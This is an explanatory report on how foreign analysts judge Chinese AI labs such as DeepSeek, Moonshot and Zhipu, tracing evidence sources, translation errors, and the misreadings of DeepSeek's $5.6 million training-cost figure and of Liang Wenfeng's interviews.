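# How outsiders assess Chinese AI labs: sources, language barriers and misreadings

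## Who the Chinese labs are and what outsiders can see of them

Dozens of Chinese companies and institutes build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Analysts in foreign governments, banks, think tanks and rival firms try to judge how good these labs are and what they aim to do, mostly from a distance and often without reading Chinese. The labs have twice surprised investors. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model and a training cost figure of $5.6 million sent shares in the chipmaker Nvidia sharply lower. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 led to another sell-off and an argument over how far behind China is.

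### The labs

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company took no outside money until June 2026, when it closed a round of more than $7 billion in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in the controlling share himself. A second, larger round followed in the autumn. By late November, press reports valued the company at about $92 billion.

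Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest downloadable model in early December 2026, according to the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It scored 337, while the best American model scored 368.

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, is a Hong Kong-listed company that came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. In November it gave subscribers GLM-5.4, which can read images as well as text, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). A much bigger model looked likely to follow in December, according to the business daily 第一财经's *AI进化速递* (2026).

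MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language and video models. Its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 at an event on 6 December 2026 and blamed the low score on a shortage of computing power, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, a report in the state-run Global Times (Chi and Xu, 2026).

Qwen is the model family of Alibaba, the e-commerce company. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Alibaba can sell through its own cloud business and maintain many models of different sizes, while the start-ups tend to concentrate on one flagship model. In October 2026 Alibaba's chairman was still promoting open source as Europe's best chance in AI.

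ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has one of the world's best video generators, Seedance, but is further behind in language models. Its co-founder Zhang Yiming reportedly told staff in autumn 2026 that the company could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, but not before 2029 or 2030, and that it planned to spend up to $70 billion. That account comes from the finance portal 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026).

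These six get most of the foreign attention, but they are not the whole field. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) adds Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, among others.

### Some terms

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Such models are usually not fully open source, because the developer doesn't release the training data and code. Outsiders can therefore test a downloaded model extensively without permission and still not learn what data and code produced it or how much it cost.

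Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. People count it in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) with the same peak computing power. A thousand chips with half the H100's peak count as 500 H100-equivalents. Real work falls short of that peak. When China Telecom trained a model on 8,192 Huawei chips, engineers got 15 to 30 percent more throughput by tuning the training system and the model's design, according to Chi and Xu, though the number of H100-equivalents would have stayed the same.

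Since October 2022, US export controls have barred the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China or required a license for it. This is why compute comes up in nearly every argument about these labs. The controls give outsiders reason to expect the labs to be weak, but any lab that has restricted chips also has reason to keep quiet about them.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Labs do this openly with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to train smaller models, built on Qwen and Llama, that imitate its reasoning and cost less to run. But a lab that distils a competitor's model may get a high score without being able to build anything like that model itself, in which case the score overstates the lab's ability.

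A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. Public tasks can leak into training data, and developers can train models to do well on them, so some testers use held-out benchmarks, whose tasks they never publish. Other rankings, such as Chatbot Arena, use votes from people who compare models' answers. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, who also warn that developers can game such leaderboards.

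### What a lab can do and what it intends

Outsiders want to know what a lab can do and what it is trying to do. They often answer one question with evidence that is relevant only to the other.

When a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can find out what the model does, but outsiders can't tell from the release alone why the lab published it. The lab may want standing among researchers abroad, or users who will later pay for something else. It also faces pressure from competitors that already publish their weights, and Beijing praises open source. Meinhardt and colleagues find all of these factors at work in China.

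A lab's statements about its goals do not show that it can reach them, and they may not be sincere. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in May 2026, while raising billions from investors, Liang Wenfeng repeatedly told them he was committed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. He may have meant it, or he may have said it because investors like to hear it. *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reported in July that Zhipu, too, was pursuing AGI ahead of quick profits. Yet Gul treats it as common knowledge that China cares more about practical applications than about AGI, a claim that test scores cannot settle.

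Outsiders find it even harder to interpret what a lab does not do. Zhipu finished a base model of about 745 billion parameters in January 2026 and then built GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 on it, improving each mainly through post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Investors began to wonder whether post-training was all the company could do. *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (可, 2026) reports from the company's results briefing that its founder, Tang Jie, called this a deliberate choice about where extra effort would bring the most improvement. He also said that compute was limited. Both strategy and a shortage of compute probably played a part, and outsiders cannot easily tell them apart.

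Released models also show only the minimum that a lab can do. Raschka dates each level of performance by public releases and notes that labs may have reached it earlier with private models. Spending is a better guide to a lab's intentions than speeches, because it commits money. But the $70 billion figure for ByteDance is the upper limit of a plan, and it comes from unnamed people.

### Who produces the evidence

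Almost everything outsiders know about these labs comes from somebody with a stake in how they look.

| Evidence | Who makes it, and for whom | Reason to shade it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and technical papers | Lab researchers, for developers and other researchers | They want users, recruits and a reputation, so they choose flattering tests and leave out failures |
| Statements to journalists and talks | Founders and managers, for the public, recruits and officials | They want to look ambitious, principled or politically safe |
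| Disclosures to investors and regulators | Company boards, for shareholders and stock exchanges | They want a high share price, though the law punishes outright falsehood |
| Chinese press and forums | Reporters, columnists and anonymous insiders, for Chinese readers | They want traffic or access to companies; some follow the state's line, some have a grudge |
| Outside measurement | Testers and research groups, for policymakers and customers | They want a clear, quotable number, and their assumptions can decide it |
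| Government assertions | Officials, for voters, legislatures and other governments | Washington wants its controls to look necessary, Beijing wants them to look futile |

Weights are the most reliable evidence here, since a lab cannot fake what a downloaded model does on somebody else's computer. The scores published with them are less reliable. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, CAISI, the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, found that many leading models did not perform in independent tests as their developers had reported. In the Global Times article *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, Liu (2026) repeated unchanged DeepSeek's July 2026 claim that its V4-Flash model now far surpassed an earlier one on benchmarks.

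Knowing the audience for a public statement helps in interpreting it. On 5 December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on post-training at ByteDance, warned against taking shortcuts to quick results, a rare public comment from the company on its models, according to 王 (2026), in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*. Zhu was speaking at an award ceremony for ByteDance's scholarships, and a lab would want to impress young researchers with its patience, though Zhu may well have been sincere.

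Regulatory filings give precise details that few AI analysts care about. Z.AI's *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), Zhipu's return to the Hong Kong exchange for November 2026, lists 263,059,605 shares and has nothing on models. The half-year results are more useful, with revenue of 954 million yuan, a loss of 2.07 billion and research spending of 2.13 billion. Zhipu also told investors that GLM-5.3 completed over 50 percent more coding tasks than its predecessor, but it based that claim on a test it had built itself.

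ByteDance is private and publishes no such accounts. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) attributes the figure to three people familiar with the company's finances. Chinese commentators offer their own interpretations of what little is public. One column, 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, treats a single research paper as the company's roadmap and a departure as the end of a factional fight. A foreign reader has little way of telling whether the writer has good sources or is guessing.

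In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Ho (2026) inferred labs' strategies from their job descriptions. Ho had no stake in any of the labs, but the companies wrote the advertisements to attract applicants.

Governments provide the least evidence that outsiders can check. A White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. Chi and Xu report that China's AI computing power grew 146 percent in a year, in an article about how well Chinese chips now serve Chinese models. Either claim may be accurate, but each suits the side it comes from.

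### From a Chinese original to an English headline

Most foreign readers get this evidence after it has passed from a Chinese original through a translation or English rewrite, a newsletter and a wire story to a policy memo. Details can get lost along the way, as with DeepSeek's second funding round.

DeepSeek disclosed nothing about the size of the round, so the public had only a change in the company registry and talk from people close to the deal. A Chinese report of 19 November, 东方财富网's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026), took the list of investors from the registry and attributed the valuation of 615.5 billion yuan to unnamed deal sources quoted in other media. A day later, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), a separate and otherwise careful article in English, gave the same valuation as fact. The registry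 supports only part of that figure, by showing that the new investors' vehicle holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. Dividing the reported 105.5 billion yuan raised by 17.3 percent gives about 610 billion, which is consistent with the valuation, but the 105.5 billion is also hearsay.

Translation can drop hedges, and it can also leave one company with several names. The company that Chinese papers call 智谱 is Zhipu or Z.ai in the English press, Z.AI Co., Ltd. on the Hong Kong exchange and Knowledge Atlas in Gul's article. A search for one name misses documents that use only the others.

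Some Chinese-language reports are themselves secondhand. The 金融界 item about Zhang Yiming's staff meeting cites "people familiar", but according to a note at the end, an editor compiled it from public information, so those people had spoken to someone else. The item also reports Zhang as saying that ByteDance's training data is several orders of magnitude smaller than its leading rivals'. Tang Jie puts the usual Chinese dataset at 30 to 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If ByteDance uses anything like that, its rivals would be training on thousands of trillions. Zhang may have exaggerated or meant only one kind of data, or the wording may have changed in retelling, but readers can't tell which from the item.

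Newsletters select stories and condense them. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, covers a week in which the newsletter's feed tracked 132 stories, about half of them in Chinese. According to the introduction, an AI agent drafted most of the digest, and Peng then checked and edited it. Peng notes that reports of the size of DeepSeek's round ranged from $12 billion to $15 billion. The headline puts the raise in October, but the round did not close until November.

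Wire stories spread most widely because other sites repost them, and a repost can omit details as basic as the currency. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), Moonshot was worth 35 billion US dollars. The 45.2 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars, but the S is missing from the currency symbol, so anyone who read it as US dollars got a figure almost 30 percent too high.

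Policy memos that cite a figure about a lab in passing often omit the date, the fact that the source was unnamed, and the range of estimates. Careful authors keep such details, as Meinhardt and colleagues did when they put DeepSeek's value in December 2025 at about $15 billion, called that speculative, and gave the full range of estimates, from $1 billion to $150 billion. Commentary that relies less directly on the sources is more prone to error. For example, Gul writes that Meituan entered the model race in June 2026, but Meinhardt and colleagues had included a Meituan model in their table of leading open-weight models six months earlier.

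## DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure

The $5.6 million figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which DeepSeek published in December 2024 along with V3, the general-purpose model it later turned into R1. A table in the introduction lists how many hours the company's chips ran at each stage of training. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with the same computing power but slower links between chips.

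| Stage of training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure multiplies the GPU hours it reported by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek didn't pay this rent, because it trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* gives $30,000 as the market price of an H100. At that price, buying 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, before servers, networking and electricity.

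Right after giving the total, the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that the costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3". The total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which are test runs that change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. This kind of figure is a final-run cost, meaning the rental price of the chip-hours in the run that produced the released model. It also excludes salaries, failed runs and hardware purchases.

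### Is the figure plausible?

Many people doubted even this narrow figure, but a short calculation can test it. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only part of the network: 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For V3 that gives

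6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training are about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip did roughly 340 trillion operations a second. That is about a third of an H800's peak of about 990 trillion at 16-bit precision, the usual number format for training.

The computing rate per chip implied by DeepSeek's figures is ordinary. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on 15 trillion tokens, according to the blogger Simon Willison. The same calculation for Llama gives about 330 trillion operations a second per chip.

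The research group Epoch AI made a similar check in early 2025 and found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. It thought the number of chip-hours was, if anything, high for a model of this design. Epoch AI estimated that the chips ran at only 23 percent of their peak speed, but it measured the same speed against the higher 8-bit peak because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers.

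*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper on its hardware, reports that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours. The paper gives each chip's speed as 385 or 432 trillion operations a second, depending on the counting method. Both figures are higher than the 340 trillion given by the rule of six because they include the work of comparing tokens with one another, which the rule ignores.

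DeepSeek's numbers are therefore consistent with one another. Outsiders can count the parameters in the downloaded weights, but they must rely on the company for the token and chip-hour counts. Still, DeepSeek could not easily have understated the cost by a large amount. If the chips had run at just 20 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, pre-training would have taken 4.6 million chip-hours and cost about $9 million. A $100 million run at the reported speed would have required about 280 trillion tokens, far more than the 30 to 50 trillion that Zhipu's founder called usual for Chinese labs in 2026.

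### How the figure came to mean the cost of an AI company

The first readers were specialists, and most of them understood the number. In December 2024 Willison called the training cost by far the most interesting detail in the report and concluded that a lab could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. That is right if "train" means only the final run. Interconnects warned soon afterwards that the figure should not be used to judge what frontier models cost, but investors mostly ignored the warning.

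On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks, and the general press began to notice the company. R1's paper gave no training cost at the time, so people applied V3's figure to R1. On 27 January the business newsletter Stratechery pointed out that V3's cost had been public since Christmas. It quoted DeepSeek's own caveat in full and added that "you can't replicate DeepSeek the company for $5.576 million."

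By then, most accounts omitted the caveat. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), an academic paper from February, repeated the $5.6 million figure as one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, without mentioning what the figure excludes. Even careful reporters misdescribed it. Sun and Mackenzie (2025), in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*, opened with the claim that DeepSeek had spent under $6 million "to develop its artificial intelligence system", but later correctly described the figure as the computing cost of training a model.

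In the sell-off on Monday 27 January, Nvidia had lost more than $500 billion in market value by midday, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025). It closed at $118.50, down nearly 17 percent. Its $589 billion loss was the largest any company had suffered in a day, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reported. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell more than 10 percent. Utilities also fell, since investors had expected data centres to buy a lot of electricity. But the losses were concentrated, and the broad American market index used in Hansen and Alpert's *AI Stock Rout* (2025) closed only 1.45 percent lower.

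The bearish argument was that if a leading model needs so little compute, American companies have ordered far too many chips. But it's hard to say how much of the fall was due to the $5.6 million figure, which had been public for a month without moving prices. Hansen and Alpert attributed the fall to DeepSeek's claim that R1 could do advanced tasks without the most advanced chips. Stratechery named several causes, including surprise that a Chinese lab had caught up at all and the low price of using DeepSeek's models.

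The biggest chip buyers did not act as if they believed the bearish argument. The following week, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced $75 billion of capital spending for 2025.

### The counter-reaction

Within days, analysts were objecting that the figure left out most of DeepSeek's spending. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis published the best-known estimate on 31 January. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek's total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. They called the $6 million headline figure "wrong" and compared it to treating the price of one item on a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

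The comparison is a good objection to the headline, but not to DeepSeek's paper. Patel and colleagues themselves say that the paper gives the $6 million as the chip cost of pre-training alone. Their own figure is also far too broad to be the cost of V3, because it covers chips that DeepSeek shares with the hedge fund High-Flyer and that the two companies use for trading, research and answering users' questions as well as training.

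Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on 10 February that the figure was "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". According to Sun and Mackenzie, he said this because DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of its final training round, a fraction of the total. DeepSeek had said the same in its own report. Hassabis was also defending the spending plans of Google, a competitor of DeepSeek. He said that Google's Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's models but gave no numbers that anyone could check.

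Later accounts treated the narrow figure as a false one. In June 2026, The Monexus' *The $6 Million Lie* called the training cost "almost entirely fiction" and credited SemiAnalysis with proving it. But SemiAnalysis' January 2025 estimate doesn't show that DeepSeek misstated its chip-hours.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026), which describes a system for grading AI-written research, includes a case in which an automated fact-checker assessed a sentence about V3's $5.6 million cost and wrongly labeled the figure a community estimate that was not in DeepSeek's paper. The figure appears in the paper's introduction, in both the text and a table. The checker had quoted the abstract, which gives the chip-hours but no dollar figure. The final judge upheld the checker's verdict because the sentence had also overstated the chip-hours a thousandfold, but did not correct the error about the source.

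Enthusiasts compared the $5.6 million for DeepSeek's final training run with American companies' entire budgets, and critics compared it with the $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's entire stock of servers. Because the two DeepSeek figures count different things, the larger one doesn't by itself contradict the smaller.

| Figure | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | DeepSeek | Notional rent for the chip-hours of V3's final run |
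| About $11 million to $22 million | Calculated from Interconnects' guess of two to four times the reported compute | Pre-training experiments for V3, at the same rent |
| About $500 million a year | Interconnects | Running the whole company, including staff |
| More than $500 million | Patel and colleagues | Hardware bought over the company's history |
| About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues | All servers, including those shared with High-Flyer |
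| $944 million | Patel and colleagues | Operating those servers, over an unstated period |

Only the $5.6 million figure comes from DeepSeek. The larger figures depend on guesses about how many chips the company has, and they could be very inaccurate.

DeepSeek still looks cheap in a fair comparison, though the popular story exaggerated the difference. Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of similar quality, cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so V3's final run was probably several times cheaper. At the company level, Interconnects compared DeepSeek's $500 million a year with American technology companies that were spending close to $10 billion a year or more on AI.

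### The same mistake with R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, in which DeepSeek first disclosed what R1 had cost. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 101,000 H800 chip-hours for the experimental forerunner R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training data and 41,000 for R1 itself. At $2 an hour, the total is $294,000. These stages consist mostly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed.

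R1's training started from V3's base model, which had already cost more than $5 million in chip time. The published totals for V3 and R1 add up to about $5.9 million. DeepSeek also mentions earlier experiments on a smaller model, using older A100 chips, but gives no cost for them.

The news report that *Nature* ran alongside the paper, also available as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, explains that the $294,000 was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model. Its subheading nevertheless gives $300,000 as the cost of the whole model. A Reuters story carried by CTV News contrasted the $294,000 with much higher figures for American rivals. Another site ran the same Reuters story as *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025), a headline that presents the additional cost as a correction of the earlier figure.

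The Investing.com item *DeepSeek says R1 model training cost only $294,000* (2025) wrongly pairs that sum with 512 chips running for 80 hours. Those hours cover only the last stage, which cost $82,000. Training R1-Zero had taken another 198 hours on the same chips. Dividing $294,000 by the article's chip-hours gives a rental price of over $7 per chip per hour, more than three times what DeepSeek assumed.

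If DeepSeek's numbers are right, the disclosure also settled an earlier argument. In January Patel and colleagues had said that the R1 paper deliberately left out compute because the amount would show that DeepSeek had more chips than its story suggested. The disclosed amount was about a twentieth of V3's chip-hours, on a quarter as many chips. Epoch AI did better by estimating the cost from the published training details. Its estimate of about $1 million was more than three times the disclosed cost, but Epoch had warned that the batch size, which it took from an earlier DeepSeek paper, could skew the result.

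Something similar happened two months later with Moonshot. On 6 November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of its K2 model, and the American broadcaster CNBC reported a training cost of $4.6 million. The number came from one unnamed source, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) reported that the figure added to the model's popularity and that Moonshot did not comment at first. The Decoder gave the figure as the cost of K2, while The Star gave it as the cost of K2 Thinking.

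The source of the $4.6 million figure may have meant the cost of K2's final pre-training run. *Kimi K2 Thinking* (Willison, 2025) reports that K2 Thinking has 32 billion active parameters, and iTiger's *Yang Zhilin Responds* reports that Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The calculation used for V3 then gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost $4.8 million at V3's speed and $2 an hour. So $4.6 million is believable for that run, and anyone could have estimated it from public information. That amount would leave little or nothing for the further training that made K2 into K2 Thinking.

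Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, answered a question on Reddit on 11 November about the reported cost of training Kimi K2. Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, quotes him as saying that the figure "is not an official number" and that the cost is hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments". He neither confirmed the figure nor called it false. Another English-language report, by zhangxinyue (2025), quotes him differently, with a mention of "endless iteration". At least one of the two quotations must be a paraphrase, perhaps one translated into Chinese and back.

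Some commentators drew large conclusions anyway. A United Nations University page attributes the $4.6 million to a source familiar with the matter, under a heading that describes the "compute moat", the advantage of companies with the most chips, as evaporating. One ambiguous figure from an anonymous source cannot support that conclusion.

### What a final-run cost can tell outsiders

The cost of a final training run is good evidence of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much computation a lab needs to reach a given level of performance. Chip-hours are better evidence than dollars because they don't depend on an assumed rental price. V3 needed about one-eleventh of the chip-hours of Llama 3.1 405B and did better on most tests. Since both labs ran their chips at nearly the same speed, the saving came from V3's design, which activates 37 billion parameters for each token, compared with Llama's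 405 billion. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with the smaller Llama 3 70B, which used about twice as much compute as V3 and performed much worse.

DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently, but that doesn't put it ahead of every other lab. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four each year, so a newer model should cost less to train than an equally capable older one. DeepSeek may also have distilled stronger models, as Stratechery thought likely, in which case V3 benefited from training that other companies had paid for. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency. Those labs don't publish their chip-hours, so Epoch AI based its estimate on the quality of their models.

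The figure is a very poor guide to a lab's total budget. Interconnects gives an example from its author's work on the model Tülu 3. The team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was satisfied, and only one of those runs would appear in a table like DeepSeek's. In 2026 Epoch AI compared estimates of what MiniMax and Zhipu spent on their final training runs with the research spending both companies had disclosed when they went public. Final runs made up a minority of research and development compute spending at both companies, as they had at OpenAI. DeepSeek has published no such accounts, but it would be surprising if it were an exception.

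Outsiders also can't work out from the figure how many chips a lab holds. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3, but a company with 3,000 chips or 50,000 could have published the same cost table.

V3 mostly shows what a skilled lab could do with chips that the first version of American export controls allowed, although many people also took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until the United States tightened the rules in 2023. Some evidence suggests that the controls did hurt the company. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says that policy and regulation limited its network to just over 2,000 chips, although the design could support 16,384. DeepSeek also set aside up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication between chips. Stratechery argued that nobody who could use H100s would go to such trouble.

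On the other hand, Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek had H100s as well, and a company that wants to look resourceful has a reason to play up its hardships. Outsiders can't judge the controls from the cost of one training run, because they would need to know what DeepSeek would have built with more and better chips.

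## Liang Wenfeng's interviews and the leaked investor meeting

To explain why DeepSeek trains models and why it gives them away, outsiders rely mostly on statements by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who seldom speaks to the press. Nearly everything they quote comes from three conversations. Two are interviews with Waves (暗涌), an imprint of the Chinese business-news company 36Kr, from May 2023 and July 2024. The third is an online meeting in May 2026, at which Liang talked to investors for about four hours. Someone leaked a transcript that July.

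Yu Lili (于丽丽) of Waves conducted both interviews. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), Yu asked why a hedge fund wanted to build language models. Liang replied that the goal was AGI, that curiosity drove the project, and that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for it. When Yu interviewed him again a year later, DeepSeek's V2 model had just started a price war among Chinese developers. Liang said that DeepSeek would not go closed-source and had no plans to raise money in the short term, and that he hoped other companies would build the applications.

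### How the interviews reached English readers

ChinaTalk, an American newsletter and podcast, published an annotated translation of the second interview in late 2024, when DeepSeek had released only a preview of R1. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called the company the Chinese lab to watch. Most of the world's press took no notice until the market fell on 27 January 2025. That day Fortune (2025) quoted the interview from a different translation, The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), published the same day.

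The two translations differ from each other and from the Chinese text that 暗涌 published. Yu told Liang that some people called DeepSeek the industry's catfish (鲶鱼), and he replied that it had become one by accident. In Chinese business talk, a catfish is a newcomer that forces complacent competitors to act. The term comes from a story about fishermen who put a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep them lively. ChinaTalk kept "catfish" but guessed in a note that it came from a television series about Shanghai. The China Academy wrote "disruptor", which English readers understand, but a disruptor usually pushes the old firms out, while a catfish makes them compete harder. The volunteer who translated the interviews for *The Madness of High-Flyer* kept "catfish" and linked to an explanation of the idiom.

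A more serious change affected Liang's remark that Chinese AI cannot possibly remain a follower forever (不可能永远处在跟随的位置). Both translations of the sentence are fair. But The China Academy's headline quotes him as saying "We're done following", which implies that China had already solved the problem he was describing. Liang says nothing like this in the interview. He went on to say that the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower if this didn't change.

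Liang also said that sharing its work gives a company cultural appeal (文化的吸引力). He had just been talking about how much engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work, so he probably meant that openness helps with recruitment. In ChinaTalk's version, the company is culturally attracted to open source instead. Reuters, in a story also available as Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, has him say that such a company "will have soft power", a foreign policy term that readers saw in the week when DeepSeek became a story about national rivalry.

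In another quotation, Fortune (2025) replaced Liang's "we" with "China's tech industry" in brackets. Liang had said that for thirty years "we" had cared only about making money and had neglected innovation. The brackets show that the wording was changed, and the substitute names roughly the right group, but the edited quotation no longer includes Liang in the criticism.

The China Academy mistook the outlet, 暗涌, for a person and credited the questions to an interviewer named An Yong, the Mandarin pronunciation of its name. ChinaTalk's version also attributes one question to An Yong.

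Several of these changes make Liang sound more like a spokesman for his country than he does in Chinese. The patriotic reading has some basis, though. He did say that China should contribute to technology instead of getting a free ride. Bloomberg reporters who spoke to dozens of people familiar with his work thought he had taken on DeepSeek partly to establish China in AI.

### The people in between

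A few newsletters and two university projects supply much of what English-speaking analysts read from Chinese AI sources. Jordan Schneider founded ChinaTalk, which describes itself as reader-supported and favours material relevant to American technology policy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, started ChinAI, which translates articles that Chinese readers are discussing. Tony Peng, a former technology reporter, writes Recode China AI, which follows companies and their models. Rui Ma's Tech Buzz China is aimed more at investors. Thomas des Garets Geddes founded Sinification, which translates Chinese scholars and commentators, mostly on foreign policy and the economy.

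The university projects concentrate on official texts. DigiChina, which began at the think tank New America and moved to Stanford, translates and explains laws and regulations. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which started with a large grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, translates policy documents and technical plans. Neither project usually translates founders' interviews with business magazines, so English-language readers have to wait for a newsletter or a volunteer to do it.

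In January 2025 an investor held a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek with researchers and published notes in Chinese. ChinaTalk translated them but kept the technical part for paying subscribers. The volunteer behind *The Madness of High-Flyer*, who goes by Cosmia Nebula, then translated that part too and posted it with the rest as ChinaTalk's *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* (2025). Readers without a subscription relied on this one volunteer for an English version of the technical part.

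The Chinese sourcing is just as narrow. Yu wrote both Waves interviews, and Liu Jing edited them. The most detailed early account of the 2026 investor meeting is also by a Liu Jing, apparently the same person.

Machine translation has lowered the language barrier. Sinocism (2026), Bill Bishop's newsletter on China, posted a bilingual version of a Chinese article containing the leaked transcript, noting that it had edited a translation by the AI model Claude. But a good translation reproduces the mistakes in the original. The article's introduction claims that Liang once set out a principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", which he did not do in either Waves interview.

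Editors still decide what to pass on, and they made very different choices with this document. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, published only selected questions and answers because it found parts of the transcript sensitive. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), written for Tech Buzz China, skipped most of what Liang had said and tested a few technical claims, mainly about chips.

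### Is the transcript genuine?

In June, about a month before the leak, Liu (2026) described the meeting in *DeepSeek Financing Story*. According to Liu, it took place online in mid-May, when DeepSeek had already chosen most of its investors, and each institution could send two people. Liu relied on others' memory for several quotes from Liang and warned that the exact words might differ.

The Chinese transcript that circulated in July carries a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. In the transcript, the host asks the investors not to pass on figures or share recordings. Fan and Li (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified the text and that DeepSeek had not immediately answered questions about it.

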